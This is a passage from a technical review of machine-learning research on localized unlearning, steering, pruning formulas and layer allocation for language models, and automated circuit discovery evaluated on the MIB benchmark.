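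Localization did better on LACUNA, which tests the removal of personal information such as phone numbers. The random set ranked ninth of ten with one unlearning objective, NPO, and last with another, SimNPO. But a method based on causal effects ranked first with NPO and eighth with SimNPO. The stored information was the same both times, so the best place to intervene must depend partly on the unlearning objective.

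The importance of size also makes a recent success for localized unlearning harder to interpret. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) used patching in both directions to find the parts of a model that support hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Qwen3-8B, the method lowered average accuracy on hazardous questions from 62.1% to 38.9% while keeping 95.8% of the model's general performance. Training the whole model until it forgot a similar amount kept 87.4%.

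That comparison changes both which weights are edited and how many. The method also steers its updates away from directions that matter for other tasks, which accounts for some of the benefit. When Das and Roy raised the share of editable weights from 1% to 5%, general performance fell from 96.1% to 91.8%, while accuracy on the hazardous questions fell by only 2.4 points. Editing few weights clearly helps, but these figures do not show how much the choice of weights matters.

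Another option is to try a weak version of the intervention first. Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) did this for steering in *Predictive Memory Localization*, using 3,000 questions from nine datasets. They steered at a strength of 0.1 and used the response to predict the effects at 0.25 and 0.5. They were looking for "clean" effects, which shift the model towards or away from an answer without damaging related knowledge or general abilities.

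In a test on 500 of the questions with Qwen3-1.7B, basic information about the question and the steering method predicted clean effects with an AUC of 0.670. Adding measurements of where and how clearly the model represented the answer did not change the AUC, but adding the weak trial raised it to 0.783. For predicting damage to related knowledge, the three AUCs were 0.577, 0.568 and 0.840. The gain for clean effects depended on using a flexible predictor, since a linear one with all the same information reached only 0.629.

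Jing and colleagues used these forecasts to choose a steering strength for each question, or to leave the model alone. This took about 2.6 evaluations per choice, compared with 26 for a full scan. When suppressing an answer, their method damaged related knowledge in 1.8% of cases, compared with 6.0% for a fixed strength. The weak trial is a search that takes less compute than the one it replaces, like the output score that Arad and colleagues used to select SAE features.

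The forecasts do not yet provide a way to choose permanent edits. They carried over only weakly to ROME, and they concern the relative probability of two given answers. When the model generated text freely, steering did not reliably correct its mistakes.

### Locations that change during training

A location can also be right at first and wrong later. Many methods locate the components responsible for a task, freeze everything else and then train. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, questioned whether the original location stays valid as the weights change. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B without freezing anything and repeatedly used a circuit-finding algorithm to see which connections each task relied on. To measure how far a circuit had moved, they added up the changes in every connection's causal effect:

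$$\text{CD} = \sum_{i \to j} \left| I_{\text{before}}(i \to j) - I_{\text{after}}(i \to j) \right|.$$

The circuits changed considerably, even for a task on which the model was more than 85% accurate from the start. Freezing everything outside the original circuit could therefore block components the model would otherwise have started using. But the circuits changed much more in the attention heads than in the MLPs. Chen and colleagues think this is why locating components first has appeared to work for editing and unlearning facts, which depend mainly on MLPs.

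Qian and colleagues tested whether it helps to update the location partway through unlearning. After 160 of 200 steps, their method can replace up to 10% of the selected weights. In one set of 12 runs on LACUNA, six improved and six stayed the same, with an average gain of 0.16 on a score of about 102. No run could get worse, because the method runs several options to the end, including making no change, and keeps the one with the best score. The paper reports that same score, so even this small gain may be partly luck. The revision came late and affected few weights, so an earlier or larger one might have helped more. But all the selected weights were in MLPs, where Chen and colleagues' results suggest that an old location should still be fairly accurate.

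## Deciding which weights to prune

Pruning can remove half of a model's weights, whereas unlearning targets one kind of knowledge. Researchers who prune a model usually want to keep everything it can do, but they sometimes prune to isolate a circuit.

Nobody can choose which weights to prune by trial alone. Deleting each weight of a 7-billion-weight model in turn would take 7 billion tests, which still wouldn't show the effect of deleting many at once. Practical methods therefore score the weights with a formula, which can come from a theory or from a search over formulas. An engineer can also search over how much to prune in each layer.

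### Curvature against weight size

The simplest formula is the size of the weight. Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they matter least. In the late 1980s, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, proposed estimating how much each deletion would raise the loss, which is the error that training minimises. If the weights $u_i$ change by small amounts $\delta u_i$, the loss $E$ changes by

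$$\delta E = \sum_i g_i\,\delta u_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta u_i^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} h_{ij}\,\delta u_i\,\delta u_j + \dots$$

Here $g_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to weight $i$, and $h_{ii}$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to that weight. The terms with $h_{ij}$ describe how the effect of changing one weight depends on changes to another.

Le Cun and colleagues simplified this with three approximations. Training has finished, so the loss is at a minimum and the slopes are zero. The effects of separate deletions add up, so the $h_{ij}$ terms can go. The higher-order terms are small enough to ignore. Deleting weight $k$ means changing it by $-u_k$, so the predicted increase in loss, or saliency, is

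$$s_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\,h_{kk}\,u_k^2.$$

Suppose a network has a weight of 0.5 with curvature 10 and a weight of 1 with curvature 1. Magnitude pruning deletes the smaller weight, which raises the loss by ½ × 10 × 0.5² = 1.25. Optimal Brain Damage (OBD) deletes the larger one, which raises the loss by ½ × 1 × 1² = 0.5.

The researchers tested OBD on a network with 2,578 adjustable weights that read handwritten digits. Deleting weights by saliency raised the loss much less than deleting them by size, and random deletion raised it so much that its curve would not fit on the same graph. The formula predicted the loss accurately for about the first 800 deletions, or about 30% of the weights. Beyond that, the real loss rose above the prediction, partly because the interactions between weights, which the formula neglects, became more important.

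Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, put the interactions back. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon (OBS), deletes a weight and adjusts all the others to compensate. If $H$ is the matrix of all the $h_{ij}$, the saliency becomes

$$L_q = \frac{u_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}.$$

In the example above, suppose the interaction term $h_{12}$ is 3. OBS also deletes the larger weight, but it raises the other one from 0.5 to 0.8, and the loss goes up by 0.05 instead of 0.5.

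In a network with only two weights, OBS and OBD always delete the same one, but in larger networks they can delete different ones. Hassibi and Stork trained a nine-weight network to detect whether exactly one of its two inputs was on. Magnitude pruning, OBD and OBS each deleted a different weight. The network pruned with OBS could still do the task, but the other two could not, even after retraining. In repeat tests from other starting points, the two simpler methods sometimes deleted the right weight, while OBS always did.

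Theory clearly beat the simple rule in these tests. But the derivations rely on general facts about functions near a minimum and don't explain what any weight does, so their success is not evidence that anyone understood the networks.

### Large inputs in language models

For a model with 7 billion weights, $H$ would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. SparseGPT, which Frantar and Alistarh published in 2023, avoids this by pruning one layer at a time and trying to preserve that layer's outputs on some sample text, known as calibration data. If $W$ is a weight matrix and the columns of $X$ are the layer's inputs across all the sample tokens, SparseGPT scores the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ by

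$$\frac{W_{ij}^2}{[(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}]_{jj}},$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Like OBS, it then adjusts the surviving weights.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, started from an observation about the inside of language models. Dettmers and colleagues had found that, in models with more than about 6 billion weights, a few activation dimensions have values around 100 times larger than usual. Setting these dimensions to zero badly damages the model. A small weight that reads one of them can therefore matter a great deal. A weight of 0.1 with an input of 50 contributes 5 to the output, while a weight of 1 with an input of 0.5 contributes only 0.5, yet magnitude pruning would delete the first. Sun and colleagues' method, Wanda, multiplies the size of each weight by the norm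 of its input:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2.$$

The same score follows from OBD. Deleting $W_{ij}$ changes the output at each token by $W_{ij}$ times the input, and the squares of these changes add up to $W_{ij}^2\lVert X_j\rVert_2^2$, which is Wanda's score squared. Sun and colleagues note that Wanda is like OBD applied to each output of a layer, much as SparseGPT is like OBS. The derivation doesn't depend on unusually large dimensions, but they explain why correcting for input norm matters so much in language models. If all inputs had the same norm, Wanda would rank the weights by size alone.

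The table shows results from Sun and colleagues for two LLaMA models with half their weights removed. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 6 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

| Method | Perplexity, 7B | Perplexity, 65B | Average accuracy on seven tasks, 7B | Time to score the weights, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
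| No pruning | 5.68 | 3.56 | 60.0% | – |
| Magnitude | 17.29 | 5.90 | 46.9% | – |
| SparseGPT | 7.22 | 4.57 | 54.9% | 203 seconds |
| Wanda | 7.26 | 4.57 | 54.2% | 0.54 seconds |

Wanda does about as well as SparseGPT, although it ignores interactions between weights and doesn't update the remaining ones. Its scoring is more than 300 times faster, but SparseGPT's takes only 203 seconds, so the difference would matter to few engineers. Even for models with about 175 billion weights, SparseGPT takes less than four and a half hours, according to *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026).

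Interactions between weights matter more when pruning removes more of them, as they did in the digit network. When Sun and colleagues added weight adjustments to Wanda, perplexity did not improve with 50% of weights removed, but with 70% removed it fell from 84.50 to 29.65. SparseGPT also did better than Wanda on the 7B model under a stricter pattern called 2:4, which removes two of every four neighbouring weights so that Nvidia's chips can run the model faster. SparseGPT's perplexity was 11.00, compared with 11.53 for Wanda and 42.13 for magnitude pruning.

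One part of Wanda came from trial and error. Most earlier methods ranked all the weights in a layer or in the whole network together. Wanda ranks the weights feeding each output separately, which lowered its perplexity from 7.95 to 7.26. Sun and colleagues had no theoretical reason to expect this, and the same change did not help in image classifiers.

The choice of group also explains much of magnitude pruning's failure. When Sun and colleagues ranked weights by size only against others applied to the same input, perplexity fell from 17.29 to 8.86, which is 84% of the way to Wanda's result, without using activations. This fits the explanation based on large dimensions, because each input keeps half of its weights, so the most important inputs can't lose nearly all of theirs. But an engineer who had never heard of these dimensions could have found most of the improvement by trying a few ways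 of grouping the weights.

### Evolving a scoring formula

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Pruner-Zero*, searched for a better formula automatically. Their program builds formulas from a model's weights, activations and gradients, using 17 operations such as multiplication, square roots and rescaling. It starts with 50 formulas, then repeatedly combines two of the better ones, makes random changes and drops the worst formula. It scores each formula by using it to remove half of Llama-2-7B's weights and then measuring the model's perplexity. Each test takes less than five minutes, so the 50 starting formulas and 300 rounds need at most about 29 hours of testing.

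The winning formula was

$$S = |W|^2 \cdot \sigma(|G|),$$

where $G$ is the gradient, meaning how quickly the loss changes with each weight, and $\sigma$ rescales the gradients to lie between 0 and 1. On LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity, it reached a perplexity of 6.95, compared with 7.26 for Wanda. A formula designed by hand that also uses gradients, GBLM-Pruner, scored 7.15, so human designers had already found about a third of the improvement.

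The comparison favours Pruner-Zero. Its formula was selected in a search by perplexity on WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Pruner-Zero also used WikiText2 for calibration and for the perplexity test, whereas Wanda's calibration data came from C4, a collection of web pages. Some of the gain may reflect a better match between calibration and test data.

The accuracy results come from other datasets and look even better, but they are odd. Average accuracy on seven tasks was 59.6% for LLaMA-7B, almost as high as before pruning. For Llama-2-70B it was 71.1%, four points higher than for the unpruned model. Dong and colleagues suggest that pruning may remove noise or reduce overfitting, but Wanda and SparseGPT removed just as many weights from the same model and hardly changed its accuracy. The gain would have to come from something specific to Pruner-Zero's choice of weights, or from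 a difference in how the researchers ran the tests.

The evolved formula closely resembles OBD's. Both multiply the squared weight by a measure of how sensitive the loss is to that weight. OBD uses curvature as the measure, and Pruner-Zero uses the size of the gradient. OBD's derivation drops the gradient because it should average to zero in a trained network, but gradients on individual examples can still be large, and they carry information about curvature. Hassibi and Stork also built their matrix $H$ from gradients.

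Dong and colleagues argue that if the loss changes roughly in proportion to each weight, the squared error from deleting a weight is $(WG)^2$. They describe the winning formula as a version of this that rebalances the weights and gradients. They give this argument after the search, and it doesn't predict the rescaling in that formula. Theory contributed more before the search, when the researchers chose the inputs and operations by taking existing formulas apart.

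Small changes to a pruning formula can greatly change the result, which is a good reason to search. Dong and colleagues point to two variants of GBLM-Pruner that differ only in how they combine gradients from different examples. One gave a perplexity of 6.94 and the other 9,377.

### How much to prune in each layer

The methods described so far usually remove the same share of weights from every layer. Some layers can probably lose more than others. To exploit this, many methods give each layer a sensitivity score and minimise the total. They assume that a lower sum of layer errors means a better model, which is similar to OBD's assumption that the effects of separate deletions add up.

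Sieberling, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2024) showed in *EvoPress* that deleting more of a model can damage it less. Deleting one set of components from Llama-3-8B raised its perplexity from 5.54 to 188, while deleting a larger set raised it to only 24. When they deleted two to six transformer layers at random, the average damage from deleting each one separately predicted the total damage well. When they deleted eight to twelve, scores based on how much each layer changes the activations became much less reliable.

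EvoPress instead searches for how much to prune each weight matrix. It usually starts with equal sparsity everywhere, then makes random swaps that prune one matrix more and another less, keeping the total sparsity the same. To save time, it first tests new versions on a small amount of text, then compares only the best ones on a larger amount. It keeps the version whose predictions are closest to the original model's.

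The search still depends on theory in two ways. EvoPress normally uses SparseGPT to choose which weights to prune within each matrix, and its strategy of small swaps makes sense only because the effects of pruning different layers are nearly additive. Sieberling and colleagues prove that the method would find the best allocation quickly if these effects were exactly additive. In one test on a real model, they checked all 8,008 ways to delete six pairs of neighbouring layers, and EvoPress found the best one after 56 evaluations.

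The main competing method is OWL, which prunes a layer less if it contains more of the unusually large activations. Sieberling and colleagues swept OWL's settings separately for each model. The table shows Llama-3-8B's perplexity on WikiText2, which is 5.54 without pruning.

| Allocation | 50% sparsity | 60% sparsity | 70% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in every layer | 8.05 | 13.86 | 85.84 |
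| OWL | 8.13 | 12.37 | 48.07 |
| EvoPress | 7.63 | 11.02 | 28.76 |

Search did better at every sparsity level, and the text it used for selection came from a different source than the test text. At 50% sparsity, where the pruned model is most useful, OWL did not help and EvoPress helped only a little. At 70%, the gains were large, but average accuracy on a set of standard tasks still fell from 68.6% to 50.8% even with EvoPress. The full search took five to six hours for Llama-2-7B on one consumer graphics card, and a lighter version got similar results in just over an hour.

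Search had a clearer advantage for deleting whole components. When Sieberling and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama-2-7B, scoring layers by how little they change the activations took 44 seconds and left a perplexity of 23.41. The search method EvoPress took 44 minutes and left a perplexity of 10.31. SLEB, another search method, reached 9.45 in about two hours, though EvoPress did slightly better than SLEB on two other text datasets.

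The allocations EvoPress found are partly interpretable. It pruned the first layers lightly and the layers just after the middle heavily. It also kept many more weights in the matrices that determine what information attention heads copy. But when used for quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, EvoPress compressed the first layer most. A layer's importance therefore depends on the compression method, much as the best weights to change for unlearning depended on the training objective.

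Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaPruning*, use theory to set the allocation without any text or trial pruning. Their method looks at the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$, which measure how strongly a weight matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. According to heavy-tailed self-regularization theory, training creates correlations among the weights, and these produce a few very large eigenvalues. AlphaPruning fits the upper part of the distribution with

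$$p(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}$$

and prunes layers with a low $\alpha$ less, because the theory says that they have learned more.

Lu and colleagues report that AlphaPruning's average accuracy was 4.6 points higher than OWL's on LLaMA-7B at 80% sparsity. AlphaPruning also did much better on image models, which lack the large activations that OWL's rule is based on. The image results show how a rule based on a mechanism can fail where the mechanism is absent.

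AlphaPruning also involved some search. Lu and colleagues compared several measures of the weight matrices by pruning LLaMA-7B to 70% sparsity, then adopted the one that worked best. With weights selected using Wanda, pruning every layer equally gave a perplexity of 85.77. Allocating sparsity by one standard matrix norm lowered this to 59.82, while using another raised it to 246.84. The range of sparsities across layers is another setting to tune. EvoPress and AlphaPruning both beat OWL, but their main results come from different models and levels of sparsity, so they don't show which of the two is better.

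### Shuffled masks

A pruning method can work well because it removes a suitable number of weights from each layer, even if it doesn't identify which weights are important. One way to check is to shuffle the mask (the record of which weights stay) within each layer, so that each layer loses the same number of weights but at random positions.

In *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested three methods that choose a subset of a network's untrained weights and then train only that subset. Two of them, SNIP and GraSP, score the weights before training. The third finds "lottery tickets" by training the full network, removing the smallest weights and resetting the rest to their starting values. Shuffling the masks, which mark the weights to keep, did not lower the accuracy of the trained networks. Choosing the weights with scrambled images and random labels made no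 difference either.

Su and colleagues then dropped the scores. They looked at the share of weights that the existing methods kept in each layer, turned the pattern into a simple rule for how many to keep, and chose the weights within each layer at random. With 90% of the weights removed from VGG19, an image classifier, their random masks reached 93.8% accuracy. Lottery tickets and SNIP each got 93.7%, and GraSP got 93.0%.

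*Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020) found the same insensitivity to shuffling in SNIP, GraSP, magnitude pruning and a fourth method, SynFlow. Magnitude pruning is insensitive because the weights are random before training, so their sizes reflect only the spread the designer chose for each layer's starting values. Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, found that shuffling the masks or drawing new starting values hardly changed the distribution of the surviving weights.

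These results should not carry over to pruning a language model after training. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, magnitude pruning and Wanda both removed exactly half the weights in every layer, so the share removed from each layer can't explain why magnitude pruning gave a perplexity of 17.29 and Wanda gave 7.26. The weights of a trained network have had time to take on different functions, and a pruned language model often gets no further training to recover from a bad choice of weights to remove.

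A method can sometimes find weights that matter even in untrained or barely trained networks. Su and colleagues found one that passed their checks. It resets the weights to their values from partway through training instead of from the start. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) uses optimisation to search for a mask directly. Shuffling its masks lowered accuracy, especially when few weights remained. The method distributed the remaining weights across layers much as other methods did, so the benefit seems to come from the particular weights the search chose, which the scoring formulas had missed.

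### Comparing results across papers

For *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) collected results from 81 papers and pruned hundreds of models themselves. The papers used such different benchmarks and metrics that the team could not say how much pruning had improved in three decades. They released ShrinkBench, a set of standard tests, to make future comparisons easier.

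Language-model papers now mostly use the same few models and datasets, but their numbers still don't always match. *F-WANDA* (2026), which adds gradient information to Wanda, reports a perplexity of 6.85 for Llama-2-7B at 50% sparsity, the lowest of any pruning method it tested. Sun and colleagues reported 6.42 for ordinary Wanda on the same model and dataset. The two papers must have measured perplexity differently, so only comparisons within each paper mean much.

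In its own tests, *F-WANDA* scores 1.6 points higher than Wanda on the MMLU knowledge test. It takes about 2.4 times as long as Wanda to prune, but less than half as long as SparseGPT. The quality figures come from single runs, and under the 2:4 pattern the method is identical to Wanda. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* reports that *Wanda++* (2025), which also adds gradients but calculates them within each transformer layer, lowers perplexity by up to 32%. Both methods extend a hand-made formula with a quantity that theory suggests should matter, and both use gradients, as Pruner-Zero's evolved formula does.

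Wanda and SparseGPT remain common baselines, but neither is always better. On Llama-2-13B, *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (2026) found almost no difference between magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT at 10% sparsity. Wanda did better at 60%, with a perplexity of 7.02 to SparseGPT's 7.74, but SparseGPT did far better at 70%, with 18.04 to Wanda's 45.77. The paper's own method, which corrects the surviving weights with a calculation about as fast as Wanda's, reached 10.52.

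*Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) tested a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, on a range of abilities. At 60% sparsity, SparseGPT retained 75.8% of the original performance and Wanda 62.5%, the opposite order from the perplexity results on Llama-2-13B. The choice of calibration data affected SparseGPT more than Wanda, possibly because SparseGPT uses the data both to choose which weights to prune and to adjust the remaining ones.

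*Small LLMs* (2026) compared pruning with training a small model from scratch. Each pruning method removed half of a model that had already trained on 200 billion tokens, and the remainder then trained on another 50 billion. Every method beat a small model trained from scratch on only 50 billion tokens. When the small model got the full 250 billion, it caught up with the methods that remove whole layers or other large parts, but not with Wanda and SparseGPT, which remove individual weights.

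## Finding circuits by hand, by approximation and by optimisation

To find a circuit, researchers prune everything a model does not need for one task. They usually prune connections instead of weights, deciding for each pair of components whether the later one should keep receiving the earlier one's output. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in most of these studies, has 144 attention heads and 32,491 connections. Researchers have looked for circuits in it by hand, by testing connections automatically, by estimating the results of those tests, and by optimisation.

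### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They called the task indirect object identification (IOI), because the answer, "Mary", is the indirect object. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A logit is a token's score before the model turns its scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

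The team worked backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's output only along chosen routes. They took the replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names and so no right answer. At each stage they tested every head, kept the few with large effects, looked at which tokens those heads read from, and ran further experiments to check a guess about their role.

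Three heads in layers 9 and 10 copy a name to the output. When the researchers fed a name through one of these "name movers", that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 steer the name movers away from the repeated name, using information from earlier heads that detect the repetition. Together, these heads output the name that occurs only once.

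The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, and some of them have roles that would be hard to guess from the task. Two heads, for example, lower the score of the right answer. When the team disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. The team therefore analysed the circuit by hand through a series of sweeps, forming a hypothesis after each one. This took five researchers, and they didn't have time for some of the checks they wanted to do.

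The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference when the researchers replaced everything outside it with average activations. But a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model, so a high score on this test doesn't establish that an explanation is complete. The researchers also removed the same heads from both the circuit and the model. The circuit and model behaved alike when the removed heads were random or all of one class. But a greedy search found sets of heads whose removal made them differ by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original logit difference, so the circuit was still missing something important.

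Understanding the circuit led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting repetition, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. Adding "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence made the model prefer the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned John instead. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit.

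### Testing connections one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the sweeps with an algorithm called ACDC. The user supplies prompts that elicit the behaviour and corrupted prompts that don't. ACDC starts at the output and works towards the input. For each connection, it replaces the signal with the one from the corrupted prompt, runs the model, and removes the connection permanently if

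$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau.$$

Here $G$ is the full model, $H$ is what remains so far, and $H_{\text{new}}$ is $H$ without the connection. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the output probabilities differ from the full model's. A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit.

One test of ACDC used prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. Other researchers had already found the circuit for this behaviour by hand. ACDC kept 68 connections, all of them in that circuit, and recovered all five of its component types. It needed no hypothesis about how the model compares years, but people still had to choose the prompts and explain what the components do.

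ACDC can miss components that work against the right answer. On IOI, it did not find the negative heads when it used the logit difference as its metric, and with KL divergence it found them only at very low thresholds. It also runs the model separately for every connection it tests, which takes a lot of compute in large models.

### Estimating all the tests at once

Attribution patching uses calculus to estimate the results of all these tests together. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to connections. If a connection carries $e_{\text{clean}}$ on the original prompt and $e_{\text{corr}}$ on the corrupted one, the change in the metric $L$ from swapping them is roughly

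$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial e},$$

with the slope $\partial L/\partial e$ measured on the original prompt. Two runs of the model and one gradient calculation give this estimate for every connection. The user then keeps the connections with the largest scores.

Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term of the Taylor expansion behind Optimal Brain Damage, a term that Optimal Brain Damage drops. It therefore works only with a metric whose slope is not zero at the unchanged model. KL divergence from the original output won't work, because it is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its slope is zero and every connection would score zero.

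The estimate can also fail when a component is saturated, meaning that more input no longer changes its output. Suppose the metric is $\min(x, 1)$, with $x = 3$ on the original prompt and $x = 0$ on the corrupted one. Swapping the inputs lowers the metric from 1 to 0. But the slope at $x = 3$ is zero, so the estimated change is (0 − 3) × 0 = 0, and the connection looks useless.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this with integrated gradients, which average the slope at several points between the two prompts:

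$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\bigg|_{\text{input } = \; z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')}.$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the token vectors of the original and corrupted prompts. In the example, five steps put $x$ at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others, so the average slope is 0.2 and the estimate is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. With more steps, the estimate approaches the true value of −1. Hanna and colleagues found that five steps were enough in practice. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction instead.

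Like the pruning formulas, these methods use mathematics that applies to any smooth function. It speeds up a search without requiring a hypothesis about how the model does the task.

The accuracy of the approximation doesn't fully explain why the methods work. Attribution patching matched hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Yet its estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects when Syed and colleagues compared them with real patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. Hanna and colleagues report that integrated gradients don't consistently reduce the total error but are better at ranking the few most important connections.

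Errors in the approximation can make a large difference to the circuit. In a test of whether GPT-2 small follows "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb, plain attribution patching missed the connection from the input to the first multilayer perceptron, so its circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 connections. Integrated gradients avoided the problem. On IOI, circuits chosen by either approximation levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while those chosen by real patching exceeded 80%.

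### Learning a mask

Another approach is to let optimisation choose the whole circuit. Each connection $e$ gets an adjustable number $m_e$ between 0 and 1, and carries the blend $m_e z_e + (1 - m_e) z'_e$ of its original signal $z_e$ and its corrupted signal $z'_e$. Gradient descent then adjusts these numbers, which together form a mask, to minimise

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_m) + \lambda \sum_e m_e.$$

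The first term keeps the model's behaviour the same, and the second pushes connections towards removal. After training, the researchers round each number to 0 or 1. Unlike ACDC or attribution patching, this method optimises many connections together, so it can account for their interactions.

The extra freedom may also make it easier to find circuits that don't exist. Conmy and colleagues tried several methods on reset networks, which lacked the ability the original had learned in training. A mask method could still partly reproduce the target behaviour, which suggested to them that it was somewhat more prone to this error than ACDC.

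### The MIB benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared these methods on four models and four types of task. They define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is a logit difference, $N$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. If the full model scores 4, the empty circuit −4 and a circuit 2, its faithfulness is 6/8 = 0.75.

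Each method has to produce circuits of many sizes. The circuit-model distance (CMD) averages the gap between their faithfulness and 1, so zero is perfect. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used the benchmark, and the table includes two methods from it.

| Method | CMD, IOI, GPT-2 small | CMD, IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | CMD, multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
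|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Real patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients, between inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients, between activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Competition: average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Competition: better selection of connections | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

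Mueller and colleagues judged integrated gradients between inputs the best of the original methods overall. Real patching did much worse on Qwen than its approximations did, perhaps partly because it was so slow that the researchers gave it fewer examples. It also tests each connection separately, and, as in pruning, the separate effects don't necessarily add up. But the learned mask, which considers connections together, did not come first either.

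The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit. Integrated gradients between activations separated the circuit's connections from the others with an AUC of 0.81. The learned mask scored 0.74, and real patching scored 0.28, which is worse than random scores.

The competition entries improved the search further. One team averaged the scores from three attribution methods with those from a learned mask. Another resampled the prompts and dropped connections whose effect was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Neither approach was best in every case. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, the second team's CMD was 0.45, worse than the 0.14 for integrated gradients between inputs.

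The averaging method did best on the benchmark's other circuit metric, which rewards high task performance instead of similarity to the model. On IOI in GPT-2 small it scored 2.43, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients between inputs. A score above 1 means the circuits gave the right answer a larger advantage than the full model did. They did so by leaving out components that suppress that answer, which makes them poor explanations of the full model.

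### Looking for a hypothesised variable

MIB's second track does require a hypothesis about the task. For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis is that the model first computes the position of the right answer, then looks up the letter at that position. To test this, the researchers run the model on a different question and copy the values of the features that supposedly represent the position into the run on the original question. If the right answer to the other question was fourth, the model should now give the fourth letter in the original one. The score is the percentage of cases in which the output changes as predicted.

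Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses optimisation to learn which directions in the activations to swap. The main alternative learns a mask over ready-made features, either SAE features or the individual numbers in an activation (which MIB calls neurons). The table gives averages over layers.

| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, simple multiple choice, Gemma-2 2B | 77% | 63% | 51% | 44% |
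| Answer position, science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | 74% | 69% | 55% | 47% |
| Continent of a city, Gemma-2 2B | 75% | 66% | 64% | 48% |
| Country of a city, Llama-3.1 8B | 58% | 53% | 50% | 47% |
| Carried digit in addition, Llama-3.1 8B | 54% | 47% | 38% | 35% |

DAS usually did best, as expected, since it is the only method that learns its features for the variable in question. SAE features were generally no better than neurons, which is a fairer comparison because both are ready-made and selected by the same method. SAEs also did poorly in probing and on AxBench. A theory about the task supplied the variable to look for, but directions learned by search were more useful than a dictionary based on the theory of superposition.

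The hypothesis about carrying a digit had little support. Results in Gemma-2 were at chance, so the model may add numbers some other way or represent the carry in a form these methods can't detect.

In the competition, one team extended DAS with nonlinear functions. On Llama-3.1 this raised the score for a city's country from 58% to 70% but did not help with the carried digit. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method might itself learn to compute the variable, even if the model never uses it.

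### How the choice of ablation changes the result

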